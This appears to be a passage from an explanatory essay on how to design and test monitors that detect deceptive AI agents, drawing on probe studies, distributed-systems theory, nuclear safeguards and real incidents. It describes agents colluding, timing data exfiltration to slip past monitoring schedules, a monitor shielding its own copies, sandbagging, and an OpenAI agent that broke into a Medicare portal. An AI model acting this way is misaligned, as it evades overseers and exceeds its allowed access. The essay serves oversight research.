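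Mohsin and Rahman's explanation is that every colluder in the earlier tests had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do about it. To separate the instruction from the decision, they added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The published type of probe did not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A second published method, which detects unusual internal states, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

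Their own best probe, trained with refusers as examples of honest agents, at first separated the groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence stating that they had decided not to take part. When the researchers removed the instructions and that sentence before running the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.61.

They also found that the timing of a test can inflate its results. If testers score a committee after it votes, a rule that only checks for votes for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.99. The same rule detects nothing before the vote, when an alarm could still prevent the harm. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder publicly argued for their option before the vote, so a monitor that read only the discussion had almost no evidence of collusion.

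Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into the models' weights and left it out of the prompts. Probes trained only on instructed agents still identified the colluders, with an AUROC of 0.995. This is the most encouraging result, though the researchers caution that the probes may have detected some other trace of the extra training.

The experiment closest to spontaneous collusion gave every agent the same invitation and let each one choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices distinguished joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the invitation was removed, so the decision leaves some internal trace. At a false alarm rate of 1%, however, the probe caught only 45% of the attempts. If ten of 10,000 group discussions were collusive, it would catch four or five of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

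## How fast a distributed system can detect and act

Martin's auditors reported him the same afternoon, but the report sat in an inbox for three weeks and he got away. Even if deception leaves evidence at once, monitors need time to observe the evidence and recognise what it means. If the rules require several of them to confirm an alarm, they need time to agree, and then someone has to respond. The total must be shorter than the time until the harm becomes irreversible:

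$$t_{\text{observe}} + t_{\text{recognise}} + t_{\text{agree}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

### A correct alarm that comes too late

Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's customer records starts copying them to an outside server at 02:00. The copying takes 40 minutes, and once it finishes, nobody can get the data back.

| Step | Time taken | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| The monitors receive the next batch of logs | 10 minutes | 02:10 |
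| One monitor recognises the copying | 2 minutes | 02:12 |
| Two others check and confirm it | 6 minutes | 02:18 |
| An engineer wakes up, reads the alert and cuts off the agent | 30 minutes | 02:48 |

The engineer is eight minutes too late, even though no monitor made a mistake. This scheme would get a perfect score on a test that counts only alarms. A monitor that read ten times as fast would save less than two minutes, so the engineer would still be too late.

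If software cut off the agent as soon as the monitors agreed, it would stop the copying at 02:18, with 45% of the records already copied. If any single monitor could trigger the cutoff, the copying would stop at 02:12, with 30% copied, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work. The company could also hold every large export for an hour before sending it, which would give the engineer plenty of time but delay legitimate exports too.

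The ten-minute wait for logs is the worst case, but an agent that knows the schedule can bring it about by starting just after a batch has gone. This matters more when checks are rare. If monitors look once an hour, on the hour, 40 minutes of copying that starts at a random moment has a two in three chance of overlapping a check. An agent that knows the schedule can start at one minute past and avoid them all. If the checks come at unpredictable times, averaging one an hour, the chance that at least one falls within the 40 minutes is

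$$1 - e^{-40/60} \approx 49\%,$$

whenever the agent starts.

### Why agreement takes time

In the earlier payments example, nobody could tell that a payment was unauthorised until someone compared the two monitors' records. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this *distributed knowledge*, meaning that the group's members have the facts between them but none can draw the conclusion alone. After one set of messages lets somebody find out, a second set is needed to tell everybody else. Voting protocols that tolerate faulty machines need further rounds of messages.

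Even then, the monitors may not be able to act together. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with the *coordinated-attack problem*, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and might never arrive.

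General A sends a messenger to General B with the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back to confirm. But B won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that too, and so on.

No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages that would be enough. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general must attack even if the message didn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. The number can't be zero either, because B would then never have heard of the plan.

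What the generals lack is *common knowledge*. Both must know about the attack, both must know that both know, and so on without end. If $E\varphi$ means "everyone knows $\varphi$", then common knowledge of $\varphi$ is

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge EE\varphi \wedge EEE\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Each message that arrives adds at most one level, so the generals never get them all.

Common knowledge can matter even when everyone already knows the fact. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father keeps asking whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both keep saying no. But if he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, they say no once and then yes. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes the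 first time.

The announcement wouldn't have helped if he had made it to each child privately, because Alice has to know that Bob heard it. Private alerts to five overseers are likewise less useful than one alert that all five see each other receive.

Reliable delivery doesn't solve the problem if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose a message with no time stamp arrives either at once or after one second. One second after sending it, the sender knows that it has arrived. The recipient doesn't know when it was sent, so she has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows it has arrived. The message may have taken a second to reach her, so the sender can't be sure that she knows this until two seconds after sending it. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes another second, and there is no last level.

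Perfectly synchronised clocks would let both sides treat the message as received at an agreed time, but real clocks are never perfectly synchronised. Halpern and Moses prove that a group can attain common knowledge only in a system that supports exactly simultaneous action, which practical distributed systems can't guarantee.

### What monitors can achieve instead

This result rules out certainty but still allows a high probability. If each messenger has an independent 90% chance of getting through, and A sends ten with the same message, the chance that none arrives is one in ten billion. The generals' problem is also unusually harsh because attacking alone is a disaster. A monitor that pauses an AI alone usually does little harm, so it can act without waiting for the others.

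Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can often attain. One corresponds to everybody acting eventually, and another to everybody acting within a fixed interval of each other. (*Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) develops a further version that can arise in changing settings where the traditional one can't.)

Whether a weaker form is good enough depends on the job. Suppose an AI runs in three data centres and needs ten seconds to copy itself elsewhere after it notices that one has shut down. It has no time to escape if all three shut down within five seconds of each other, but it does if the shutdowns are spread over a minute. A designer can specify the longest acceptable gap between the first and last shutdown and test whether the system stays within it. However, passing that test shows little if the AI can interfere with the network and delay the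 shutdown order.

### PeerReview

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a working system in which computers monitor each other, and proves what it will detect. The system was designed for networks whose members belong to different organisations and may not trust each other.

Each computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Every entry includes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

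$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, s_k, t_k, H(c_k)),$$

where $H$ is the fingerprinting function and $s_k$, $t_k$ and $c_k$ are the entry's number, type and content. Changing an old entry would therefore change every later fingerprint. The computer signs its latest fingerprint and sends it along with each message, so others hold proof of what the log contained. This makes the log *tamper-evident*, which Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, explains as meaning that nobody can edit it inconspicuously.

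A dishonest computer might keep two logs. Suppose a server has ten units of storage to lend, and promises eight to one client and five to another. Each promise looks valid on its own, and the server could show each client a log that omits the promise to the other. To prevent this, the clients pass the signed fingerprints to the server's *witnesses*, other computers that check it. The witnesses then require the server to produce a single log that matches all the fingerprints.

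The witnesses also check the server's behaviour by feeding the inputs from the log to a *reference implementation*, a copy of the program the server is supposed to run, and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. Any difference proves that the server is faulty, and anybody can repeat the check.

A server that doesn't answer is harder to judge because it may only be slow. The other computers *suspect* it until it answers, but *expose* it only when they have proof.

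The guarantee is that if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct computer, directly or through a chain of messages, every correct computer will eventually expose or permanently suspect either the culprit or a faulty accomplice that passed on the effects. Every correct computer will also eventually and permanently suspect any computer that never acknowledges a correct computer's message. No correct computer will ever expose another correct one or suspect it forever.

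Eventual detection can be quick. The longest possible delay depends on how often witnesses audit and how long computers hold fingerprints before passing them on. In the experiments, witnesses audited every ten seconds. In one experiment, three faulty computers in an email network claimed that a stored item did not exist, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer.

The checking uses a lot of computing and network capacity, though. With two witnesses for each file server, the servers could handle only about a third as many requests. In the email network, using five witnesses per computer increased average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

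The number of witnesses each computer needs depends on how much risk the operator accepts. If up to 100 of 1,000 computers may be faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that at least one of them isn't faulty. With six witnesses chosen at random, the chance that all six are faulty is about one in a million. Across all 1,000 computers, the chance that any of them has only faulty witnesses is about one in 1,000.

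PeerReview detects a fault only after the fault has affected a correct computer. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore say that PeerReview isn't sufficient by itself where faults do serious and irreversible damage, such as making a cash machine pay out money.

### Honesty has no reference program

Some of PeerReview's assumptions carry over to AI oversight much better than others.

| What PeerReview assumes | Counterpart when an AI may be deceiving |
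|---|---|
| Messages between correct computers eventually arrive | Ordinary networks usually manage this |
| Nobody can forge signatures or fingerprints | Standard cryptography can provide this |
| The same inputs always produce the same outputs | Possible in principle, if the log includes every random choice |
| The witnesses have a reference program | Available for fixed rules, but not for honesty |
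| Each computer is correct or has a correct witness | Needs a monitor that can recognise deception |

The reference program is the main obstacle. Replaying a log on a second copy of the same AI would show whether somebody had edited the answers or swapped the model. But if the original answers were deceptive, the copy would produce the same answers, so the replay would not reveal the deception.

The witnesses could catch the lie by replay only if they had an AI that they already knew to be honest and that always gave exactly the answer the first AI should have given. Anyone who had such an AI could use it instead of the first. Two honest AIs may answer the same question differently, so a difference alone would not prove that the first AI lied.

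A correct witness in PeerReview only has to run the right software. AI oversight has no reference program, so a correct witness has to judge whether a statement is deceptive, which is the problem the scheme was supposed to solve.

PeerReview also shares two limits with the ledger proposals, as Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge. A log can accurately record a false report, such as when a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale. A participant can also defeat the purpose of the rules without breaking any.

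The design remains useful for parts of an AI's work that follow exact rules. For example, a short program can check the rule "No payment without a recorded approval", and replay can show whether the component that enforces the rule worked correctly. A developer could honestly promise to detect violations of that rule within, say, 15 seconds, and people could test that promise, though it is much narrower than a promise to make deception visible.

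### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Devices can check that they have reached the real service using its *certificate*, a digital document in which a certification authority vouches that the holder controls the address. Someone with a false certificate could impersonate the service to any device that trusts the issuing authority, if they could also intercept the device's traffic.

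After hackers used a Dutch certificate authority to issue hundreds of false certificates in 2011, engineers created Certificate Transparency. It is meant to detect false certificates rather than prevent them, using public logs where anyone can look for certificates they didn't authorise.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had been testing its own systems and had entered the wrong address. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

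Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates some of these public logs and sells a service that includes alerts about suspicious certificates. It lists three failures of its own: its alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1, it hadn't built good enough filters for the huge number of certificates it manages, and it hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

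Once outsiders noticed the certificates, the response was faster but still not prompt. A post about them appeared on the forum Hacker News early on 1 September. Cloudflare received reports on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged the priority of both. Later on the morning of 3 September, the team saw a message on a public mailing list and declared an incident at 12:08. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a public notice posted the same day, pointed out that three of the certificates were still valid. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and the next morning Fina revoked the last three, one of which had been valid for more than 100 days.

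Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. Cloudflare calls the detection lucky. Browsers generally require certificates to be in the public logs, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't, so the certificates would have worked in those programs even if Fina had not logged them.

Nobody was trying to hide the certificates, and anyone could have found them by searching the log for one address, which required no subtle judgement. They still went unnoticed for a year and a half.

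### Detecting a breach and telling the victim

In the 2026 breach of an Australian government website, the victim heard about it only after a further delay once the developer had found out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get into one health agency's data, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the data included health statistics and internal file names, and that neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had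 accessed patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

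The same stages took very different amounts of time in the two cases:

| Delay | 1.1.1.1 certificates | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the event until somebody recognised it | 561 days, from the first certificate to the first public post | At most 54 days |
| From then until somebody told the victim | About 23 hours | At least 29 days |
| From the first message until the victim took notice | About 30 hours | Almost 36 hours |
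| From then until the victim confirmed the problem | About an hour | 4 days |

OpenAI told Forlini that it had not notified the government for three months because it hadn't known about the breach. That explains the delay until August, but not the four weeks that followed. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded this again in October, when its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers.

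A better monitor could have shortened only the first delay. The others depended on who had a duty to tell whom, how soon, and whether anyone was reading the inbox. These later delays mattered even though the agent already had the data, because someone else could have found and used the same weakness. Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September, 87 days after the breach. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI knew about the breach but the agency did not.

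## How to test a claim

Testers have to follow a case from the deceptive act to the response. No test of OpenAI's monitors would have revealed the neglected inbox at Services Australia. Before testing starts, the scheme's author has to say what result would count as a failure.

Taken literally, the claim that an oversight system is "manipulation-proof" is refuted by one missed lie. In practice, its defenders can explain the lie away by replying that the AI only made a mistake, that it was cleverer than any AI they had in mind, or that the system would have caught the lie eventually.

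### The measurable form

To be testable, a claim has to state:

- which kinds of deception the scheme catches
- how capable the deceiving AI is, and what it has access to
- how likely the scheme is to catch it
- how soon
- how often honest behaviour sets off an alarm

Write $D$ for the listed kinds of deception and $A$ for the listed AI systems, each with its access. The claim is then

$$\Pr(\text{alarm within time } \tau \mid d, a) \ge 1 - \beta \quad \text{for every } d \in D \text{ and } a \in A,$$

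$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest}) \le \alpha,$$

where $\beta$ is the highest acceptable miss rate and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable false alarm rate.

The words "for every" matter. A scheme that always catches 99 kinds of deception and always misses the hundredth has an average miss rate of 1% if all kinds are equally common. But an AI that discovers the hundredth kind can use it every time.

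### What nuclear inspectors aim for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has stated its goals in roughly this form for decades. It inspects nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, and a government that is doing so has good reason to hide it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines most of the terms. The time limits below come from the 2001 edition and apply to countries where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear material.

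| Part of the claim | IAEA's answer |
|---|---|
| What it tries to detect | The loss of a *significant quantity*, roughly enough that a bomb can't be ruled out: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium |
| Who might take it | A government that already has the facilities to turn it into bomb parts, and that conceals the theft |
| Probability of detection | 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the level of checking |
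| Time limit | One month, three months or one year, depending on the material |
| False alarm rate | Generally small, for example 1% |

None of these probabilities is 100%, and the lowest is 20%. Outsiders can also use the numbers to find weaknesses. For example, the IAEA estimates that plutonium metal could become bomb components in seven to ten days, but the time limit for plutonium already separated from used reactor fuel is one month. A government that started with the metal could finish the components well before the limit ran out.

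The agency works out how many items to inspect from

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and $D$ is now the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a thief who wants 8 kg must empty four. Inspectors need to check 438 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, 160 for a 50% chance and 55 for a 20% chance.

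Inspectors also have to recognise an emptied container when they pick it. If the thief has left dummies that the instrument detects only half the time, checking 438 containers gives about a 63% chance of detecting the theft. If the thief instead takes 100 grams from each of 80 containers, inspectors need to check only 29 for a 90% chance of picking one of the 80, but they have to notice that 5% of its contents are missing. AI overseers face the same choice between reading many logs quickly to find a large lie and reading a few very carefully to find small distortions.

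The IAEA assumes concealment from the start. Its list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, tampering with cameras and seals, and borrowing material from another plant during inspections. When it works out how a country could obtain bomb material, it considers what is technically possible, without judging whether the government intends to do it. Both practices would suit AI oversight, where intentions are even harder to establish.

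### Rewriting a slogan

Suppose a company advertises: "Our network of independent monitors makes it impossible for an AI agent to deceive you." A measurable version might read:

> When an agent reports that a safety test passed but the test failed or never ran, we raise an alarm within ten minutes of the report in at least 99% of cases. This holds if the agent uses one of the models on our list and can edit the code but not the monitors' logs. We raise an alarm on at most 0.1% of true reports.

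This claim is less exciting, but a customer could check whether it is true. Its gaps are also easy to see. It doesn't cover an agent that persuades a manager to cancel the safety test, or one that gains access to the logs. A customer worried about these can ask for a separate claim about each.

It also covers false reports made for any reason, so testers don't have to establish what the agent intended. To claim that it detects *deception*, the company needs further evidence that its monitors can distinguish a lie from a mistake.

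### Planted cases

The testers need cases where they know the right answer. They can let agents do real coding work, then alter some of the runs so that the safety test fails but the agent still reports a pass. They should pair each altered run with a run of the same task in which the agent's report is true.

Before running the monitors, the testers can check whether the deception leaves a trace. They give a person the full records of 20 pairs of runs and ask which run in each pair is deceptive. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the person does no better than guessing, that counts against the claim, although they may have missed something. If the two records in a pair are identical in every channel, the claim is false for that kind of case.

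The testers then mix the planted cases into ordinary work and count misses and false alarms. A miss rate clearly above 1% for any listed kind of false report refutes the claim, as does a false alarm rate clearly above 0.1%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, checked a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models. It measured how often the monitor missed examples that people had identified by hand. It reported the monitor's results as lower bounds, because the monitor could have missed some cheating. This caution is sensible because people tend to find the obvious examples, so a miss rate measured on those examples is probably too low.

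### Honest but weaker systems

Suppose a detector is meant to find models that hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. It flags nine of ten models that testers told to hide the ability, and none of ten honest ones. But if all ten honest models were good at the task, the detector may just be flagging low scores.

To find out, the testers should add ten honest models that are bad at the task. If the detector flags eight of them, it is detecting weakness, not concealment. The result counts against the claim whenever the detector flags honest models at close to the rate it flags concealing ones.

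Mahran proves that one kind of test for concealment would flag the wrong models. In the *echo test*, an evaluator sends a message and accepts any reply that it can't tell apart from that message. A model that confuses two messages the evaluator can distinguish will fail once the evaluator has tried both. A more perceptive model can always pass. If the evaluator tries every message and treats failure as a sign of concealment, it will flag every honest model with weaker perception and miss every model that hides its extra abilities by acting as the evaluator's equal.

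A good source of honest but weaker systems is an earlier saved version of the same model, from before it learned the skill. Nobody can be sure that such a model is honest in general, but it can't hide a skill it doesn't have. (The agents that refused to collude in Mohsin and Rahman's experiment were a similar comparison group.)

The same check applies to false reports. A careless agent may misread a failed test and sincerely report a pass. If monitors flag careless agents as often as lying ones, the monitors may still be useful, but the company should say that they detect false reports rather than lying.

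### Taking monitors away

To see whether a scheme depends on one monitor, testers can switch off each monitor in turn and repeat the test. The results for 300 planted cases might look like this:

| Monitors running | Cases missed |
|---|---|
| All five | 2 |
| All except the answer reader | 2 |
| All except the first reasoning reader | 2 |
| All except the second reasoning reader | 3 |
| All except the internal probe | 4 |
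| All except the log checker | 71 |

Without the log checker, this scheme misses 24% of the cases, so any claim that it doesn't rely on a single monitor is false. The scheme might still be good, but a customer should know that a faulty update to the log checker could disable most of it.

A monitor that makes no difference in this test may still help when someone has tampered with another monitor, so testers should repeat the test with one monitor's readings falsified.

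They should also count how often two monitors miss the same case. Suppose two monitors each miss 30 of the 300 cases. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about three. If they actually both miss 18, the correlation between their misses is

$$\frac{0.06 - 0.1^2}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.56,$$

which makes the pair worth about 1.3 independent monitors. A result like this counts against any claim that multiplied the monitors' separate miss rates.

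The testers have to calculate this correlation on deceptive cases only. Deception is rare in ordinary work, so two monitors that rarely raise an alarm will agree almost all the time, even if they never catch the same deception.

### A reason to stay silent

Ordinary planted cases don't test whether a monitor will report the things it tends to hide. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a monitor that protected its own copies but judged nearly all other transcripts accurately. It would have passed any test that left out its copies.

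Testers can give a monitor the same log twice, in separate sessions, changing only whether it has a reason to stay silent. The deceptive agent might be a stranger in one version and a copy of the monitor in the other. Or one version might add an offer to overlook the monitor's own mistakes in return for its silence. Suppose the monitor reports 190 out of 200 deceptions when it has no such reason, but only 160 when it has one. It evidently recognised at least some of the deceptions it failed to report.

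A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, and it counts against the claim that monitors report honestly. If there is no drop, the testers learn only that these temptations didn't work. The monitor may have detected that the offers were fake.

### Drills and outside testers

A response drill starts with a planted case and ends when somebody has contained the problem. It should come without warning, sometimes at night or on a holiday. If the scheme relies on telling another organisation, the drill should include sending a report to that organisation's inbox.

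Suppose the company also promises that its staff will stop the agent within 30 minutes in at least 95% of cases. If they finish on time in all of 59 drills, that supports the promise with 95% confidence. If four of the first 20 drills run late, the promise is probably false, because a scheme that kept it would have four or more late drills in 20 less than 2% of the time. The designers should set the time limit before the drills, using an estimate of how fast the harm could happen. Otherwise, they may be tempted to set it at whatever the drills achieve.

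People who didn't design the scheme should run all of these tests. Designers tend to think of the same tricks when building a monitor and planting cases for it, so a good score may only show that the monitor catches the tricks they thought of. If the monitor misses none of the designers' 300 cases but 12 of an outside team's 300, the claimed miss rate of 1% is almost certainly too low. With a true rate of 1%, 12 or more misses would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests.

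Nuclear inspectors follow the same principle. The IAEA says that if an operator removes material and leaves the records unchanged, an inspector can detect this only by measuring the containers. AISI also gave the two jobs to separate teams in its auditing game for sandbagging, which evaluated ten detection methods.

Outside testers need to see the design, because a real attacker might learn it too. They should also agree with the designers beforehand on what counts as a miss, and publish the result whatever it is.

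### How many cases are enough

If a scheme has a miss rate of $p$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent planted cases is $(1-p)^n$. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

A scheme with a miss rate of 1% or more would get a perfect score on 300 cases less than 5% of the time. A perfect score therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases.

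| Miss rate to rule out | Planted cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so supporting a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest cases with no alarm.

A single miss doesn't necessarily refute the claim, but the testers then need about 470 cases to support the same 1% bound. They should choose the number of cases before they start, because otherwise they could keep adding cases until the result looks good. If the designers repair a monitor after a miss, they have a new scheme, and the count starts again.

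Requiring a perfect score is also harsh, because a scheme that misses only 0.5% of cases, half the rate the claim allows, would catch all 300 only 22% of the time. Designers who want a good chance of passing should ask for a longer test that permits a few misses.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 cases are really 30 tricks with ten small variations of each. If misses on variations of the same trick have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of monitors, applied to cases instead, gives

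$$\frac{300}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 55.$$

The perfect score then only bounds the miss rate at about 5%. If the monitors always catch either all or none of a trick's variations, the 300 cases count as only 30 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 10%.

A large AI developer could run three million cases, since OpenAI's monitor already reads tens of millions of sessions. It would be harder to make cases that are realistic, different from each other and correctly labelled. At ten minutes each, writing them by hand would take one person more than 250 working years. An AI model could write them much faster, but they might cover only the kinds of deception that model tends to generate.

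### Three programs that fail once in a million runs

If monitors' errors were independent, testers could multiply their separate miss rates to get the joint rate. If three such monitors each miss at most 1% of cases and one alarm is enough, the joint miss rate would be at most one in a million. Testers could support the separate rates with 300 cases, instead of the three million needed to test the joint rate directly.

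Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA analysed this shortcut for software that people's lives depend on. In their example, Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions of a program that vote on each result. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second, or 3,600 times an hour. The system fails when at least two versions fail on the same run. If their failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about

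$$3 \times (10^{-6})^2 \times 3{,}600 \approx 10^{-8},$$

or one failure in 100 million hours.

Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli can say only that the chance is somewhere between zero and about

$$3 \times 10^{-6} \times 3{,}600 \approx 10^{-2},$$

or one in 100 per hour. (Their upper limit counts every failure of any version. A system failure takes two versions at once, so the true maximum is half of this, which hardly changes the point.) The three programs are the same in both calculations. The assumption of independence alone accounts for a factor of about a million.

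Testing the versions together could establish independence only by showing that they fail together as rarely as multiplying their individual failure rates predicts. That requires enough runs to measure the joint failure rate directly, which is the testing that multiplying was meant to avoid.

Butler and Finelli give an example of how a shorter test can mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, they would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

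The same thing can happen with monitors. If three monitors share a blind spot that covers one deception in 1,000, a test with 300 planted cases has a 74% chance of including none from the blind spot. In that case, the testers would see no joint misses and might report a joint miss rate of one in a million when the real rate was one in 1,000.

A formula that allows for some correlation doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to show that the formula still holds for extremely rare failures. Extrapolating from how much each repair has improved a program doesn't solve it either. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to one program, assuming it ran only once a minute. To get below one failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to find and fix about 17 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 22 billion test cases.

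They conclude that experiments can refute independence but can't confirm it at this level. The remaining options are to accept a less demanding reliability target that testers can check, or to give up on establishing the target by experiment. For AI oversight, the less demanding target seems better. A company could support a claim of a 1% miss rate by testing, then limit what an agent can do so that one missed deception isn't a disaster.

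### Whether planted deception is like the real thing

The statistics apply only to deceptions like those the testers planted. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind worry most about *strategic deception*, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They doubt that researchers yet have good examples of it. Their 2025 paper, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describes three ways an apparent example can be something else.

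A model may mislead someone by reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. For example, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and the model may do this without any plan. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if she thought her opponent could see her cards.

It may also be roleplay. A well-known set of honesty tests includes a scenario where the model is a secret service agent whose facility has been breached, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins. The test would count this reply as dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction.

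Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, it wasn't lying. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

A detector could do very well on such cases and still fail on strategic deception, or the reverse, because the internal processes behind the two may have little in common. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can currently show that detectors work, not that detectors will fail.

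Testers can test whether an agent's false reports are a bluff or a habit by repeating a planted case and changing only what the overseer seems to know. Suppose the agent falsely reports a pass in 80% of cases when the overseer can't check, but in only 5% when the overseer has already seen the test results. The agent is then responding to what it can get away with. If the second figure is 78%, its false reports look more like a habit.

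Smith and colleagues also consider several ways around the problem, each with drawbacks:

- Testers can look for statements that the model knows to be false, without asking why it made them. They then have to establish what the model believes, which can be almost as hard.
- They can use only cases where the model states its plan to deceive in its written reasoning. These labels are usually clear, but a detector may learn to recognise the stated plan, and then miss a model that keeps its plan to itself.
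- They can train a false belief or a habit of lying into a model. They still have to check that the training produced the intended belief and not just the intended words.
- They can collect examples from real use. Actions give better evidence than conversation, because an agent may do something that contradicts what it says. But real cases have many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

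The claim about safety tests avoids much of this, because the logs show whether the test passed, but it is less informative about deception.

Even when the label is clear, the result can depend heavily on how testers produce the cases. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production. They kept the tasks the same and varied only how they generated the planted misbehaviour. The measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%, so a company that used only the easiest cases could honestly report a miss rate of 0.5%.

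Some planted transcripts also contain giveaways, such as reasoning about a "side task" that doesn't appear in the instructions the monitor sees. Testers can look for giveaways by asking people or other AIs to pick out the planted cases from a mixture of planted and real ones. If they can do this reliably, a good score on the planted cases is weak evidence of how well the monitor does on real ones.

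### When the AI knows it is in a test

An AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models prompts from the honesty tests and asked whether such prompts were likely in real use. The models judged most of them much less plausible than prompts from real users, and newer, larger models generally judged them least plausible. When asked who had probably written a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. Asking the question may have prompted these doubts, so the results don't show that the models consider whether a prompt is real without being asked.

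Test awareness can make a miss rate look much better than it is. Suppose an AI recognises 90% of the planted situations as tests, and makes no effort to hide what it does in them. The monitors catch all of those. In the other 10% it hides its deception carefully, and the monitors miss half. The measured miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5\%,$$

but in real use, where the AI is always careful, it would be 50%. A perfect score isn't safe either. If the AI recognised 270 of 300 cases, the perfect score on the other 30 bounds the miss rate for careful deception at only about 10%.

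Testers usually don't know which cases the AI recognised as tests. Some models mention it in their reasoning, but a model that doesn't may still have suspected a test. Testers can make recognition harder by building cases from real work and running them inside the normal system. They can then compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real tasks. A reliable difference counts against the claim. The monitors should also be unable to tell planted cases from real ones.

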